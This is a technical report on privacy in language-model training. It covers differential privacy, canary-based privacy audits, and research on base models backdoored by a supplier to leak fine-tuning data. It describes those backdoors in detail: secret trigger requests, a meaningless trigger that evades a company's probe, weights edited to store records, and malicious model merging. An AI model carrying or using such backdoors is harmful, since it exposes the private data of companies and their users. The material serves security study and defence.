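Al Mamun and colleagues also argue that enough noise to stop the ranking attack makes a model unusable. In their experiment, training on clean data at ε = 10 gave a validation loss of 4.77 (a perplexity of about 118), compared with 0.68 (a perplexity of about 2) at the lowest noise level. But the private GPT-2 of the same size in the reply-suggestion study lost much less performance at the stricter setting of ε = 1.

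The datasets differ, but batch size may explain part of the gap. The reply-suggestion study used batches of 1,024, while Al Mamun and colleagues used batches of 64 for their other GPT-2 experiments. DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, so for a given noise multiplier, making the batch 16 times as large cuts the noise in the average gradient to one sixteenth. Larger batches also use more of the data in each step, which the privacy accounting must include, but private training usually works much better with them.

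### Private training on a large scale

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) shows what private training can achieve with far more data and computing power. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model from scratch with differential privacy, running DP-SGD for 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. The noise multiplier was 0.61, so the noise in the average gradient was only about a millionth of the clipping length.

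The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may contain several short documents or part of a long one, so the protected unit is neither a person nor a document. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each repeat as a separate unit. For text in seven sequences, the general formula gives an ε of 14, which allows an attacker's chance of success to rise by a factor of up to 1.2 million. An attacker with one guess at a random nine-digit number would still have at most about a 0.12 per cent chance of success, but the formula would give no useful limit for a password from a list of 10,000.

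The table compares VaultGemma's benchmark scores with those of Gemma 3 1B (a non-private model of similar size) and the largest version of GPT-2 (from 2019). Google's *VaultGemma 1B*, the page that accompanies the download, gives the same scores for the private model.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
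| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 1B most on general knowledge, where a model has to recall particular facts. This gap does not measure the effect of differential privacy alone, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's training data and older methods.

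To test for memorisation, the developers took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no copies, either exact or differing by up to 10 per cent. Every non-private Gemma model they compared it with had memorised a detectable amount.

Most random passages occur rarely, however, so this test mainly covers text that the guarantee protects well. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They kept only the 14,460 passages whose first half had a single continuation in that collection.

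| Model | Exact copies, one attempt | Exact copies, five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion) | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 10.7% | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 13.6% | Not reported |

VaultGemma reproduced about 30 per cent fewer passages than Llama 3.2 or Gemma 2, which is a modest reduction for an ε of 2. One of the passages it completed was a SHA-1 hash, a long string of letters and digits that a model could hardly produce from general knowledge.

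This does not contradict the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur hundreds of times on the web. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm that it contained every passage or count the copies. They also sent the model 200 simple prompts for contact details and twice obtained real people's details, but say that this is not evidence of memorisation. Neither their tests nor Google's involved poisoned data.

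### What private training costs in accuracy

Both poisoning studies judged how much privacy harmed the model by how well it predicted text. This measure can miss a loss of factual accuracy, which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examine in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on more than 20,000 Wikipedia articles, asked it to write articles from their titles and checked the claims against the originals. Private models often predicted text better than the non-private one, as measured by perplexity, but still made fewer correct claims.

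The table gives the average percentage of claims that an automatic checker judged correct. The articles about AI mostly covered products that GPT-J could not have known about before fine-tuning. The bottom three rows are for models that were not fine-tuned on these articles.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
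| GPT-J fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| VaultGemma, ε = 2 | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 |

Fine-tuning without privacy raised accuracy on the AI articles by 4.8 percentage points. At ε = 16, the gain was only 0.9 points, although the difference between these two models was not statistically significant at every level of analysis. At ε = 8, the model was no more accurate on AI than before fine-tuning. Yet ε = 8 is a weak guarantee for an easily guessed secret. If the training data contains one copy of a password from a list of 10,000, an attacker's single guess could still succeed up to about 30 per cent of the time.

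Human reviewers found a similar decline. In the AI articles that the automatic checker had rated more highly, they judged that the source supported 54 per cent of the non-private model's claims but only 32 per cent of the claims from the model at ε = 16. Private fine-tuning did not significantly damage what GPT-J had learned in pretraining, but the private models had trouble learning new facts and tended to invent answers instead of leaving the facts out.

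In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues added invented facts to GPT-2's training data and varied how often each one appeared. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass through the data. At ε = 30, it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even though it trained on the most frequent facts 900 times over 15 passes.

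This effect can help a company protect repeated secrets. The general formula gives no useful limit for a password that appears in 60 records at ε = 13, but noise may still prevent the model from learning it. This fits the reply-suggestion results, in which ten copies did not leak at ε = 1. But DP-SGD limits the learning of both passwords and facts that the company wants the model to learn, so this protection also removes useful knowledge. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency and no poison, and it measured the probability of the right answer, not its rank among the alternatives.

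Companies no longer need to build the software themselves. In a 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha presented JAX Privacy, the open-source library behind VaultGemma, as a tool for fine-tuning on private data. Having too little data may be a greater obstacle. The crowdsourced datasets that Furukawa and Oprea poisoned contained about 5,000 examples, less than 1 per cent of the number of sequences in one VaultGemma batch. With so little data, the noise needed for a strong guarantee could remove much of the benefit of fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea did not test differential privacy against their attack.

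## Checking a privacy guarantee with planted data

A company that trains with DP-SGD calculates its ε rather than measuring it. The figure is correct only if the proof, the code and the assumptions about the data are all correct. A privacy audit checks the figure by attacking models trained with the method. The guarantee covers every record in every possible dataset, so the auditor looks for a case in which a record leaks as much as possible, and may plant poisoned data to create one. Ordinary canaries, such as random numbers in normal sentences, mostly measure how much a typical secret leaks.

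The difference can be large. Tramèr and colleagues took the 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images that were hardest to identify as training data through membership inference. With false alarms limited to 0.1 per cent, membership inference identified 0.1 per cent of these images, no better than chance. After the researchers planted four mislabelled copies of each image, it identified 43 per cent. They suggest that audits with worst-case canaries might therefore measure most users' privacy more accurately than audits with ordinary ones.

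### From counts to a lower bound

The auditor trains many models on a dataset that contains the canary and equally many on the same dataset without it. They then choose a test, for instance that a model has trained on the canary if its loss on the canary is below some threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the canary that the test flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other models that it flags by mistake. Differential privacy requires that TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, so:

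ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the test flags 30 per cent of the models trained with the canary and 0.1 per cent of the others, and δ is 0.00001. The lower bound on ε is ln(0.29999 / 0.001), or about 5.7. If the company had claimed ε = 2, the claim would be false, because at that ε the test could flag at most about 0.7 per cent of the models trained with the canary.

For the CIFAR-10 images above, the formula gives a bound of zero without poison and about 6.1 with it. Those models had no privacy guarantee to violate, but an auditor who tested only typical images in clean data would have found nothing wrong.

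Both rates are estimates, and a few lucky guesses can distort them. If the test flags one model correctly and none by mistake, the formula gives an infinite ε. Auditors therefore use a low estimate of the TPR and a high estimate of the FPR, usually Clopper–Pearson limits, which are exact confidence limits for a proportion. The table applies these limits to the example, with 95 per cent confidence overall.

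| Models of each kind | Flagged with canary | Flagged without | TPR at least | FPR at most | ε at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.0056 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 0.291 | 0.0018 | 5.1 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 100 | 0.297 | 0.0012 | 5.5 |

The number of trials also caps the lower bound on ε that an audit can produce. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, calculate that 1,000 trials without a mistake would give a bound of only 5.60. An audit of that size could not refute a claim of ε = 8, even if the training code added no noise.

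Auditors can also mislead themselves by choosing the test after seeing the results, so careful auditors set the threshold on separate models that they then discard. Trying several canaries and reporting the best is also misleading unless the confidence limits allow for it. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) accounts for this by setting one overall error rate of 5 per cent for five canaries with four limits each. It also calculates a second bound from the models that the test does not flag and reports the larger of the two.

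If the two datasets differ by k copies of a canary, the auditor must also divide the bound by k (when δ is negligible), because the claimed ε covers one record. Poison in both datasets needs no correction, since the datasets still differ only by the canary.

### What a high or low result means

A lower bound above the claimed ε means that the claimed guarantee does not hold, barring the small chance of error that the confidence level allows. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited published code that trained a classifier of handwritten digits to 98.9 per cent accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21. Their canary was a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without, and their test flagged 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε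 was at least 2.79.

The cause was a coding mistake. The program divided by the batch size once too often when calculating how much one record could change an update, so the noise it added was too small by a factor of 4,096. The researchers knew of two similar mistakes in other code for private training. They also say that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 per cent confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

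The code can also be correct while an assumption is false. In Debenedetti and colleagues' deduplication experiment, for example, DP-SGD worked as designed at ε = 1, but the bound for the whole process was 7.5.

A low bound does not prove that a model is private, because a better canary or a better test might have found more leakage. Nicole Mitchell and colleagues at Google, in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, call low measured leakage "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for privacy. They recommend using audits alongside formal methods such as DP-SGD.

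### Stronger canaries and stronger auditors

Obvious poisoning attacks work badly against DP-SGD because they usually rely on planted records causing large updates, which clipping shortens. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) found that a standard backdoor gave a bound of at most 0.11 on pictures of clothing, even when gradients were clipped and no noise was added.

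The auditors designed a canary that does not depend on size. It pushes the model in the direction where the ordinary data varies least, so even a clipped update stands out. On shopping records, with a claimed ε of 4, this canary gave a bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for ordinary membership inference. The auditors trained 500 models on each dataset, plus another 1,000 to set the threshold.

Random starting parameters hid much of the leakage. On the clothing pictures, again at a claimed ε of 4, the bound was between 0.08 and 0.54 with the usual random starting parameters, depending on the clipping length. When every model started from the same parameters, the bound was between 0.71 and 0.89. DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting parameters, so an auditor may use the same ones for every model.

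Nasr and colleagues gave the auditor more power in six stages, to find out which powers matter:

1. The auditor adds a random record and sees only the finished model's output.
2. The auditor designs the record to be as revealing as possible.
3. The auditor also sees the model after every update.
4. The auditor replaces the planted record during training.
5. The auditor writes a gradient directly, without needing a record that would produce it.
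6. The auditor also designs the rest of the dataset and sets the learning rate to zero, so that nothing obscures the planted gradient.

At a claimed ε of 4, the first auditor obtained a bound of 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and the last obtained 3.6. The first auditor's test flagged 1.7 per cent of models correctly and 0.2 per cent by mistake. The formula alone would give an ε of about 2.1 for those rates, so most of the fall to 0.31 comes from the confidence limits. The experiments with the first auditor took 3,000 GPU-hours.

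The sixth case would never occur in practice, because a model with a learning rate of zero learns nothing. It is meant to show that the calculation behind DP-SGD has little slack, so a company cannot assume that the true ε is far below the calculated one. Seeing every intermediate model helped the attacker only slightly. Writing gradients helped more, and a malicious participant in federated learning can do this, although someone who contributes text to a dataset can't.

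Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) later got closer to the claimed figure without seeing the intermediate models. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, they chose starting parameters that made the canary as visible as possible. At a claimed ε of 10, they obtained 7.21 on handwritten digits and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 training records each. With the full datasets, they obtained 6.48 and 4.96. Whoever supplies a base model can similarly choose the parameters from which fine-tuning starts.

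### Auditing in a single training run

Training a large language model a thousand times to check a privacy guarantee is impractical, so Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use many canaries in a single run. They flip a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, train the model, and score every canary. They then guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may make no guess about the rest.

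If training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess has a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of being right. This limit is 73 per cent at ε = 1 and 98 per cent at ε = 4. An auditor who gets 800 of 1,000 guesses right can therefore conclude, after allowing for chance, that ε is at least about 1.2. The proof shows that the independent coin flips are almost as useful as independent training runs, provided δ is small.

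The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries among 50,000 training images. For claimed ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they obtained bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78 to 76 per cent at ε = 8. The auditor again set gradients directly and saw every update.

The table compares audits of models with a claimed ε of 4.

| Audit | Planted data | What the auditor sees | ε at least | Training runs |
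|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, weakest auditor | One random image | Final model | 0.31 | 1,000 trials |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Records designed to survive clipping | Final model | 0.46 | 1,000, plus 1,000 for the threshold |
| Steinke and colleagues | 5,000 gradients | Every update | 1.8 | 1 |
| Nasr and colleagues, strongest auditor | A gradient and the whole dataset | Every update | 3.6 | 1,000 trials |

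Auditing with a single run loses some precision. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method does not recover the full ε even for a single release of a number with Gaussian noise, however carefully the auditor tunes it. Better canaries regain some of that precision. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) automatically adjusted images to make them easier to detect and obtained higher bounds than with standard canaries. The gains were less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of what the model memorises.

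### Canaries for language models

Auditors of image classifiers can mislabel a picture, but ordinary text has no label to change. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) audited the private fine-tuning of Gemma 2 on a set of conversations. Its canaries were tokens that never occurred in those conversations. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, also built canaries from rare tokens. They obtained a bound of about 1 for a model with a claimed ε of 4, without training shadow models, inserting gradients or seeing the model at every step.

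Mitchell and colleagues compared several designs on Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on Enron emails. Each audit used one training run, with 3,000 canaries in the data and 3,000 similar ones left out. They scored each canary by how much more probable fine-tuning had made it. The designs included:

- text that a language model wrote with its randomness turned up
- random tokens
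- a pair of rare tokens repeated 30 times
- real emails
- a fixed template filled with an invented name, age, address and phone number

The machine-written text was the easiest to detect. Purely random tokens were harder to detect unless each canary appeared 30 times, so the strangest text is not always the best canary. When the researchers asked the model to complete the last ten tokens of a canary, moderately random text leaked most. The template is the most like a sensitive pattern, but it leaked less than the best machine-written text on both tests, so an auditor who uses only realistic personal records could underestimate the worst-case leakage.

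Most of these experiments did not use differential privacy. In a smaller set that used DP-SGD, the machine-written canaries still leaked in some cases where every other type showed negligible leakage.

Mitchell and colleagues report leakage as μ, not ε. It is the distance between two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, that would be as hard to tell apart as models trained with and without the canary. *SnapAudit* (2025), which audits private prompting of language models, gives the formula and a way to convert the result into ε:

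μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve. For the earlier rates of 0.30 and 0.001, μ is about 2.6, which converts to an ε of about 13.7 at δ = 0.00001, compared with 5.7 from the simple ratio. The higher figure assumes that the privacy loss follows the pattern of Gaussian noise, which might not hold if the code contains a mistake. Comparing ε values from different audits therefore requires checking which method each one used.

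Some audits need no planted data. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses random strings that already occur in training text, such as cryptographic hashes, login keys and shortened web addresses. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format for comparison, so the audit does not require retraining the model. But the auditor cannot choose how often a string occurs or what surrounds it, so the method is a poor test of the worst case.

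Nobody appears to have published an audit of a privately trained language model that pairs each canary with poison like that in *Truth Serum*. An auditor could put the same poison in both datasets, for example many copies of the canary's opening with a wrong continuation, and add the canary itself to only one. Any bound above the claimed ε would then show that the guarantee fails when an attacker has planted data to expose someone else's record.

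## Base models built to leak fine-tuning data

The supplier of a base model can cause a company's fine-tuning data to leak without planting records in it, so screening the data for planted records won't detect the attack. The supplier alters the model to make any data it is later fine-tuned on easier to extract, publishes it for download, and then queries the company's product as an ordinary customer.

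### A model trained to repeat users' questions

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, consider a model supplier who wants the questions in a company's fine-tuning data. Before releasing the model, the supplier trains it to respond to a secret request that names an opening word, such as "What". The model replies with a question from its training data that starts with that word. The supplier also trains it to indicate when there is no such question.

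The model learns a general link between the secret request and the questions it has trained on, and this link survives fine-tuning. After the company trains the model on new questions, the same request makes it output those instead. To measure how well the link carried over, the researchers compared what the model wrote after "Please" in reply to the request with what it had learned to predict after "Please" in users' questions. The KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they match, was 0.61 for an ordinary model and 0.11 for the backdoored one.

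Tests of the attack used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each model was trained for five passes on 5,000 private records, either general instructions from a dataset called Dolly or a mixture of financial and general questions. The attacker saw only the text the models produced. In the realistic setting, the attacker took the 50 to 300 most common opening words from public datasets, dropped those that did not seem to appear in the private records, and sampled 2,000 replies for each remaining word. At best, this recovered 76.3 per cent of the questions word for word.

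An attacker who knew every word that opened a training question, and how many questions started with each, recovered 94.9 per cent of the questions from Qwen2.5-32B. The attack took 200 replies per training question, or a million in total, and a company might notice that volume.

The attacker in the realistic setting had some information about Dolly, because the public word list drew partly on it. This probably made little difference, because a version of the backdoor that used no opening words recovered 41.3 per cent of the Dolly questions from Qwen2.5-7B with 15,000 replies. The standard version recovered 39.6 per cent, and the figure for a model without a backdoor was 5.0 per cent.

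Benchmark scores would not have warned the company. The backdoored Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the same as the clean version, and was slightly better at following instructions. Keeping the base model's name secret would not help much, because the supplier can add a second backdoor that identifies the model by producing a fixed reply to a nonsense message. Zhang and colleagues got that reply from their fine-tuned Qwen model in 99 of 100 attempts and from Llama in 81.

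### Why the loss on questions matters

The attack relies on the company training the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers. TRL, a popular fine-tuning library from Hugging Face, does this by default in the version the researchers used, so a company may do it without deciding to.

Zhang and colleagues compared each reply with the closest training question and measured leakage as the proportion of the two texts made up of a shared beginning. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly, with ten replies for each opening word.

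| Base model | Loss calculated on | Average match | Best match in ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Questions and answers | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| Backdoored | Questions and answers | 29.8% | 63.5% |
| Backdoored | Answers only | 5.2% | 14.3% |

Training on answers alone reduced the backdoored model's leakage to below that of a clean model trained in the usual way. The researchers do not report how this affected the quality of the answers.

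Zhang and colleagues leave extracting answers to future work, but a supplier who expected companies to exclude questions from the loss could try to build a model that repeats answers instead.

### Probing, longer training and differential privacy

A company might test a base model by fine-tuning it and then asking it, in plain words, to repeat its training questions. This test does not reduce the model's quality, and it worked when the supplier's secret request was also in plain words. Zhang and colleagues then let the supplier adapt by using a meaningless string as the secret request.

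| Base model | Request | Questions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Company's plain request | 4.6% |
| Backdoor with a plain secret request | Company's, in different words | 26.7% |
| Backdoor with a plain secret request | Supplier's own | 39.6% |
| Backdoor with a meaningless secret request | Company's plain request | 6.2% |
| Backdoor with a meaningless secret request | Supplier's own | 35.9% |

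The adapted backdoor leaked nearly as much as before, but the company's probe now recovered only 1.6 percentage points more than it did from a clean model. A company that rejected models over such a small difference would probably reject clean ones too.

Fine-tuning for longer made the attack stronger without the supplier needing to adapt it, although longer training might have been expected to make the model forget the backdoor. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average match rose from 10.5 per cent after one pass to 44.2 per cent after five and 62.9 per cent after ten. The main results give a lower figure of 29.8 per cent after five passes, perhaps because the learning rate followed a different schedule. The researchers do not report how the extra passes affected the model's usefulness.

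The same figures suggest that shorter training might help. After two passes, the best match in ten replies was 26.8 per cent, about the same as for a clean model after five. Nobody has tested this as a defence, and two passes may be too few for the model to learn its task. An attacker who drew thousands of replies would also recover more than one who drew ten.

Zhang and colleagues used DP-SGD, a differentially private training method, to fine-tune a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 mathematics problems, then tested the model on 500 new ones.

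| ε | Problems solved | Average match | Best match in ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 14.0% | 50.9% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| 50 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.9% | 3.0% |

Differential privacy stopped this attack at every setting tested, but the model solved between 67 and 91 per cent fewer problems. Training also took about one and a half times as much memory and time. The paper does not give the model's score before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether private training damaged existing skills or taught the model little. Ordinary fine-tuning in the paper used batches of 48. If private training did too, larger batches might have preserved more accuracy.

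The top row is also the best evidence that the attack works on mathematics. Another table in the paper, supposedly for the same dataset, repeats the finance results exactly, presumably by mistake.

The supplier did not adapt to differential privacy. At ε = 100 the guarantee means almost nothing in practice, so the low leakage in that row shows only that noise disrupted this particular backdoor.

Common changes to training and deployment gave less protection. LoRA left the average match almost unchanged on Qwen2.5-7B, at 30.6 per cent, and lowered it from 43.3 to 40.0 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. Storing the finished models' parameters with 8-bit precision did not help. When the company added 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, Llama's refusal rate for extraction requests rose from 1.8 to 11.9 per cent. The attacker restored the average match to 44.9 per cent by sampling three times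 as many replies and discarding the refusals.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why they did not test older defences against backdoors. Some blend the suspicious model with a clean one, which the company does not have. Others look for a trigger in the data, but here the attacker sends the trigger only after the product's release. Methods that make a model unlearn a backdoor usually require knowing the trigger first.

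### Weights altered to store records

A supplier can also edit the model's parameters directly so that fine-tuning copies individual records into them. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, do this with single units of a neural network. Such a unit multiplies its input x by weights w, adds a number b called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive:

output = max(0, w · x + b)

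When a record activates the unit, the training update changes both w and b:

change in w = −learning rate × g × x

change in b = −learning rate × g

Here g measures how strongly the loss depends on the unit's output. An attacker who knows the original values and can read the new ones can divide the first change by the second to recover the input x. Later records would normally overwrite this copy of the input, so Feng and Tramèr built units that the first large update switches off. The copy then survives thousands of further updates.

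The attacker usually needs the fine-tuned model's parameters to read the copies of the fine-tuning data. With these parameters, the researchers recovered questions nearly perfectly from BERT, an older text model, and recognisable pictures from an image classifier. They also recovered a picture from a very small network using only queries, fewer than 10,000 of them, but they had to send it arbitrary numbers as input, which a chatbot would not allow.

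The altered models also performed worse. The altered image classifier was 82.6 per cent accurate and the original 95.0 per cent, so a company that compared the two would probably notice. Fine-tuning sometimes failed completely, and the published results leave out those runs. Feng and Tramèr studied classifiers in which the company updated every parameter, and did not test LoRA or models that generate text.

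They also designed a model to challenge the usual optimism about differential privacy. To find out whether a particular record is in the company's data, the supplier builds the model so that only that record activates a certain unit, and activates it so strongly that nearly all of the record's gradient falls on a few known weights. DP-SGD shortens the gradient but does not change which weights it falls on. Each time the record comes up in training, it pushes those weights in the same direction and only the added noise hides it, which is the worst case that DP-SGD's privacy calculation assumes.

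The researchers fine-tuned a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 while keeping its early layers fixed. The attacker could query only the finished model and see its scores. The table shows how close the attack came to the limit when the company trained only the final layer.

| Claimed ε | Share of claimed ε reached | ε at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 72% | 3.6 |
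| 8 | 72% | 5.8 |

By comparison, the weakest auditor in the study by Nasr and colleagues also saw only a finished model's output and reached about 8 per cent of the claimed ε. Feng and Tramèr calculated their figures from the probabilities that the attack should produce, without training hundreds of models. Their calculation assumes that the whole gradient falls on the chosen weights. In practice at least 97 per cent of it did, and the shortfall lowers the bounds slightly.

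The leakage stayed below the claimed ε, so the guarantee held. But companies often choose a weak setting such as ε = 8 because they believe real leakage will be far lower, and a malicious supplier can make that belief false. The Zhang backdoor failed at ε = 100, but that is no reason to use ε = 100 with an untrusted base model.

### Recognising and completing known records

A supplier may already hold records that it suspects are in a company's fine-tuning data. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, built base models that make membership inference on such records easier. The supplier trains the model to memorise all these candidate records. During the company's fine-tuning, the model retains the candidates that are in the company's data and begins to forget the others, so the difference in loss between the two groups grows. The supplier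 needs the candidate records and access to the finished model's probabilities.

The researchers tested this on the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, using Wikipedia text to which they had added personal records ten times each. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the attack identified 87.4 per cent of the target records that were in the data, compared with 4.9 per cent when the base model was clean. It also identified 66 per cent of similar records that the supplier had not targeted. The loss on ordinary text after fine-tuning was 3.19 with either base model.

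The table shows how common training and deployment choices changed the result.

| Company's choice | Identified, clean base | Identified, altered base |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Random noise added to word embeddings (NEFTune) | 4.8% | 72.5% |
| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| LoRA with 8-bit base parameters | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| LoRA with 4-bit base parameters | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Finished model stored in 8-bit form | 4.9% | 69.6% |
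| Finished model stored in 4-bit form | 4.5% | 15.0% |
| Only the five highest probabilities released | 2.8% | 44.8% |

LoRA with 4-bit parameters reduced the attack's success to the level seen with ordinary fine-tuning on a clean base model, but it raised the loss from 3.19 to 3.43, a perplexity increase of about 27 per cent. The supplier in these tests did not know which method the company would use and did not adapt the attack to it.

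Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Flourish*, turned unlearning, a technique for making models forget data, into an attack. The base model's supplier raises its loss on distorted copies of the target records while limiting the damage to its performance on ordinary text. When the company fine-tunes the model, it then overfits the real records more than usual. Membership inference requires candidate records and access to the model's loss, while extraction requires the beginning of each record, normally the first fifth, but only text output from the model.

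The table gives the number of records that the attacker completed correctly out of 500, using Llama 2 7B.

| Data and training method | Clean base | Altered base |
|---|---|---|
| News abstracts, full fine-tuning | 93 | 177 |
| News abstracts, LoRA | 6 | 18 |
| Personal data, full fine-tuning | 8 | 32 |
| Personal data, LoRA | 0 | 5 |

Repetition made the attack much more effective. When each personal record occurred ten times in the training data, the attacker completed 402 of the 500 records, so deduplication remains useful even if the base model is malicious. In the personal-data experiment, the fully fine-tuned Llama model's perplexity rose from 9.15 to about 11, although Rashid and colleagues describe the attack's effect on model quality as negligible.

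They also tested differential privacy. Without it, one extraction attack recovered 19 records from the altered model and 8 from a clean one. With it, the attack recovered four records from the altered model at ε = 10 and five at ε = 50, and none from the clean model at either setting. Perplexity rose from about 65 to 100 at ε = 10 and was still 97 under the weaker guarantee of ε = 50. The researchers consider models with perplexity this high almost unusable. The supplier did not adapt the attack to the defence.

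LoRA helped much more against the attacks in these two studies than against the secret request. This may be because the secret request triggers a behaviour already present in the base parameters, which LoRA leaves unchanged. The other attacks depend on how much fine-tuning changes the loss on each record, and LoRA reduces that change.

### Merging with a downloaded model

A company can expose private data without fine-tuning a malicious model at all. Suppose it has already fine-tuned a model on private records and wants to add mathematical skill. It can download a mathematics model derived from the same base and merge the two:

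merged = base + λ₁ × (private − base) + λ₂ × (downloaded − base)

Each name stands for a model's parameters, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each model's changes to include. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs*, trained a downloadable model to fill in personal details missing from a text, then disguised it as a specialist in mathematics, medicine or coding. The merged model keeps this ability and can apply it to records the private model has memorised.

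The attacker sees only text but needs the rest of the record around the missing detail, which someone with a scrubbed copy would have. The attacker also needs some private data of the same kind to train the malicious model.

On Enron emails, the best available attack recovered 11–20 per cent of details before merging and 20–32 per cent after, depending on the model. On court cases, the share rose from 7–15 per cent to 11–17 per cent. The paper also reports increases of several hundred per cent, but these compare results from the attacker's special request before and after merging, and the private model had never learned to follow that request.

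Some of the increase may come from better guessing. Places were the easiest details to recover from the emails and court cases, and gender was the easiest in a third dataset. The researchers could have checked this by prompting the merged model to complete records that neither parent had trained on.

Guo and colleagues did not test a defence, but they suggest removing the parts of the model that respond to the attacker's request, which would require finding them first. TIES, a more sophisticated merging method that discards small parameter changes and resolves conflicts between models, passed on the malicious ability more effectively than the simpler methods did.

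### Choosing a base model and training it safely

A company can start by getting the model from a publisher it trusts and using a checksum to check that nobody has altered the file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change produces a different code. Wen and colleagues recommend that publishers release checksums and that users insist on them, because this makes it harder to pass off altered copies of well-known models. A matching checksum shows that the company has the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher trained the model honestly.

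Before using real data, a company could also fine-tune the candidate model and one from an unrelated supplier on the same invented records, then compare how much each leaks. This might expose the model built by Wen and colleagues, which also made untargeted records easier to identify. The comparison would probably miss a backdoor triggered only by a meaningless string. None of the five studies tried this as a defence.

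A company that accepts data from strangers is at risk even if no one has tampered with its base model. Furukawa and Oprea compared their attack, which plants about 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data, with Zhang and colleagues' backdoor. The table shows the share of questions that each method recovered almost word for word.

| Model | OpenMathInstruct, backdoored base | OpenMathInstruct, planted data | AceReason, backdoored base | AceReason, planted data |
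|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.89% | 6.48% | 0.99% | 1.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53% | 2.77% | 2.21% | 6.07% |
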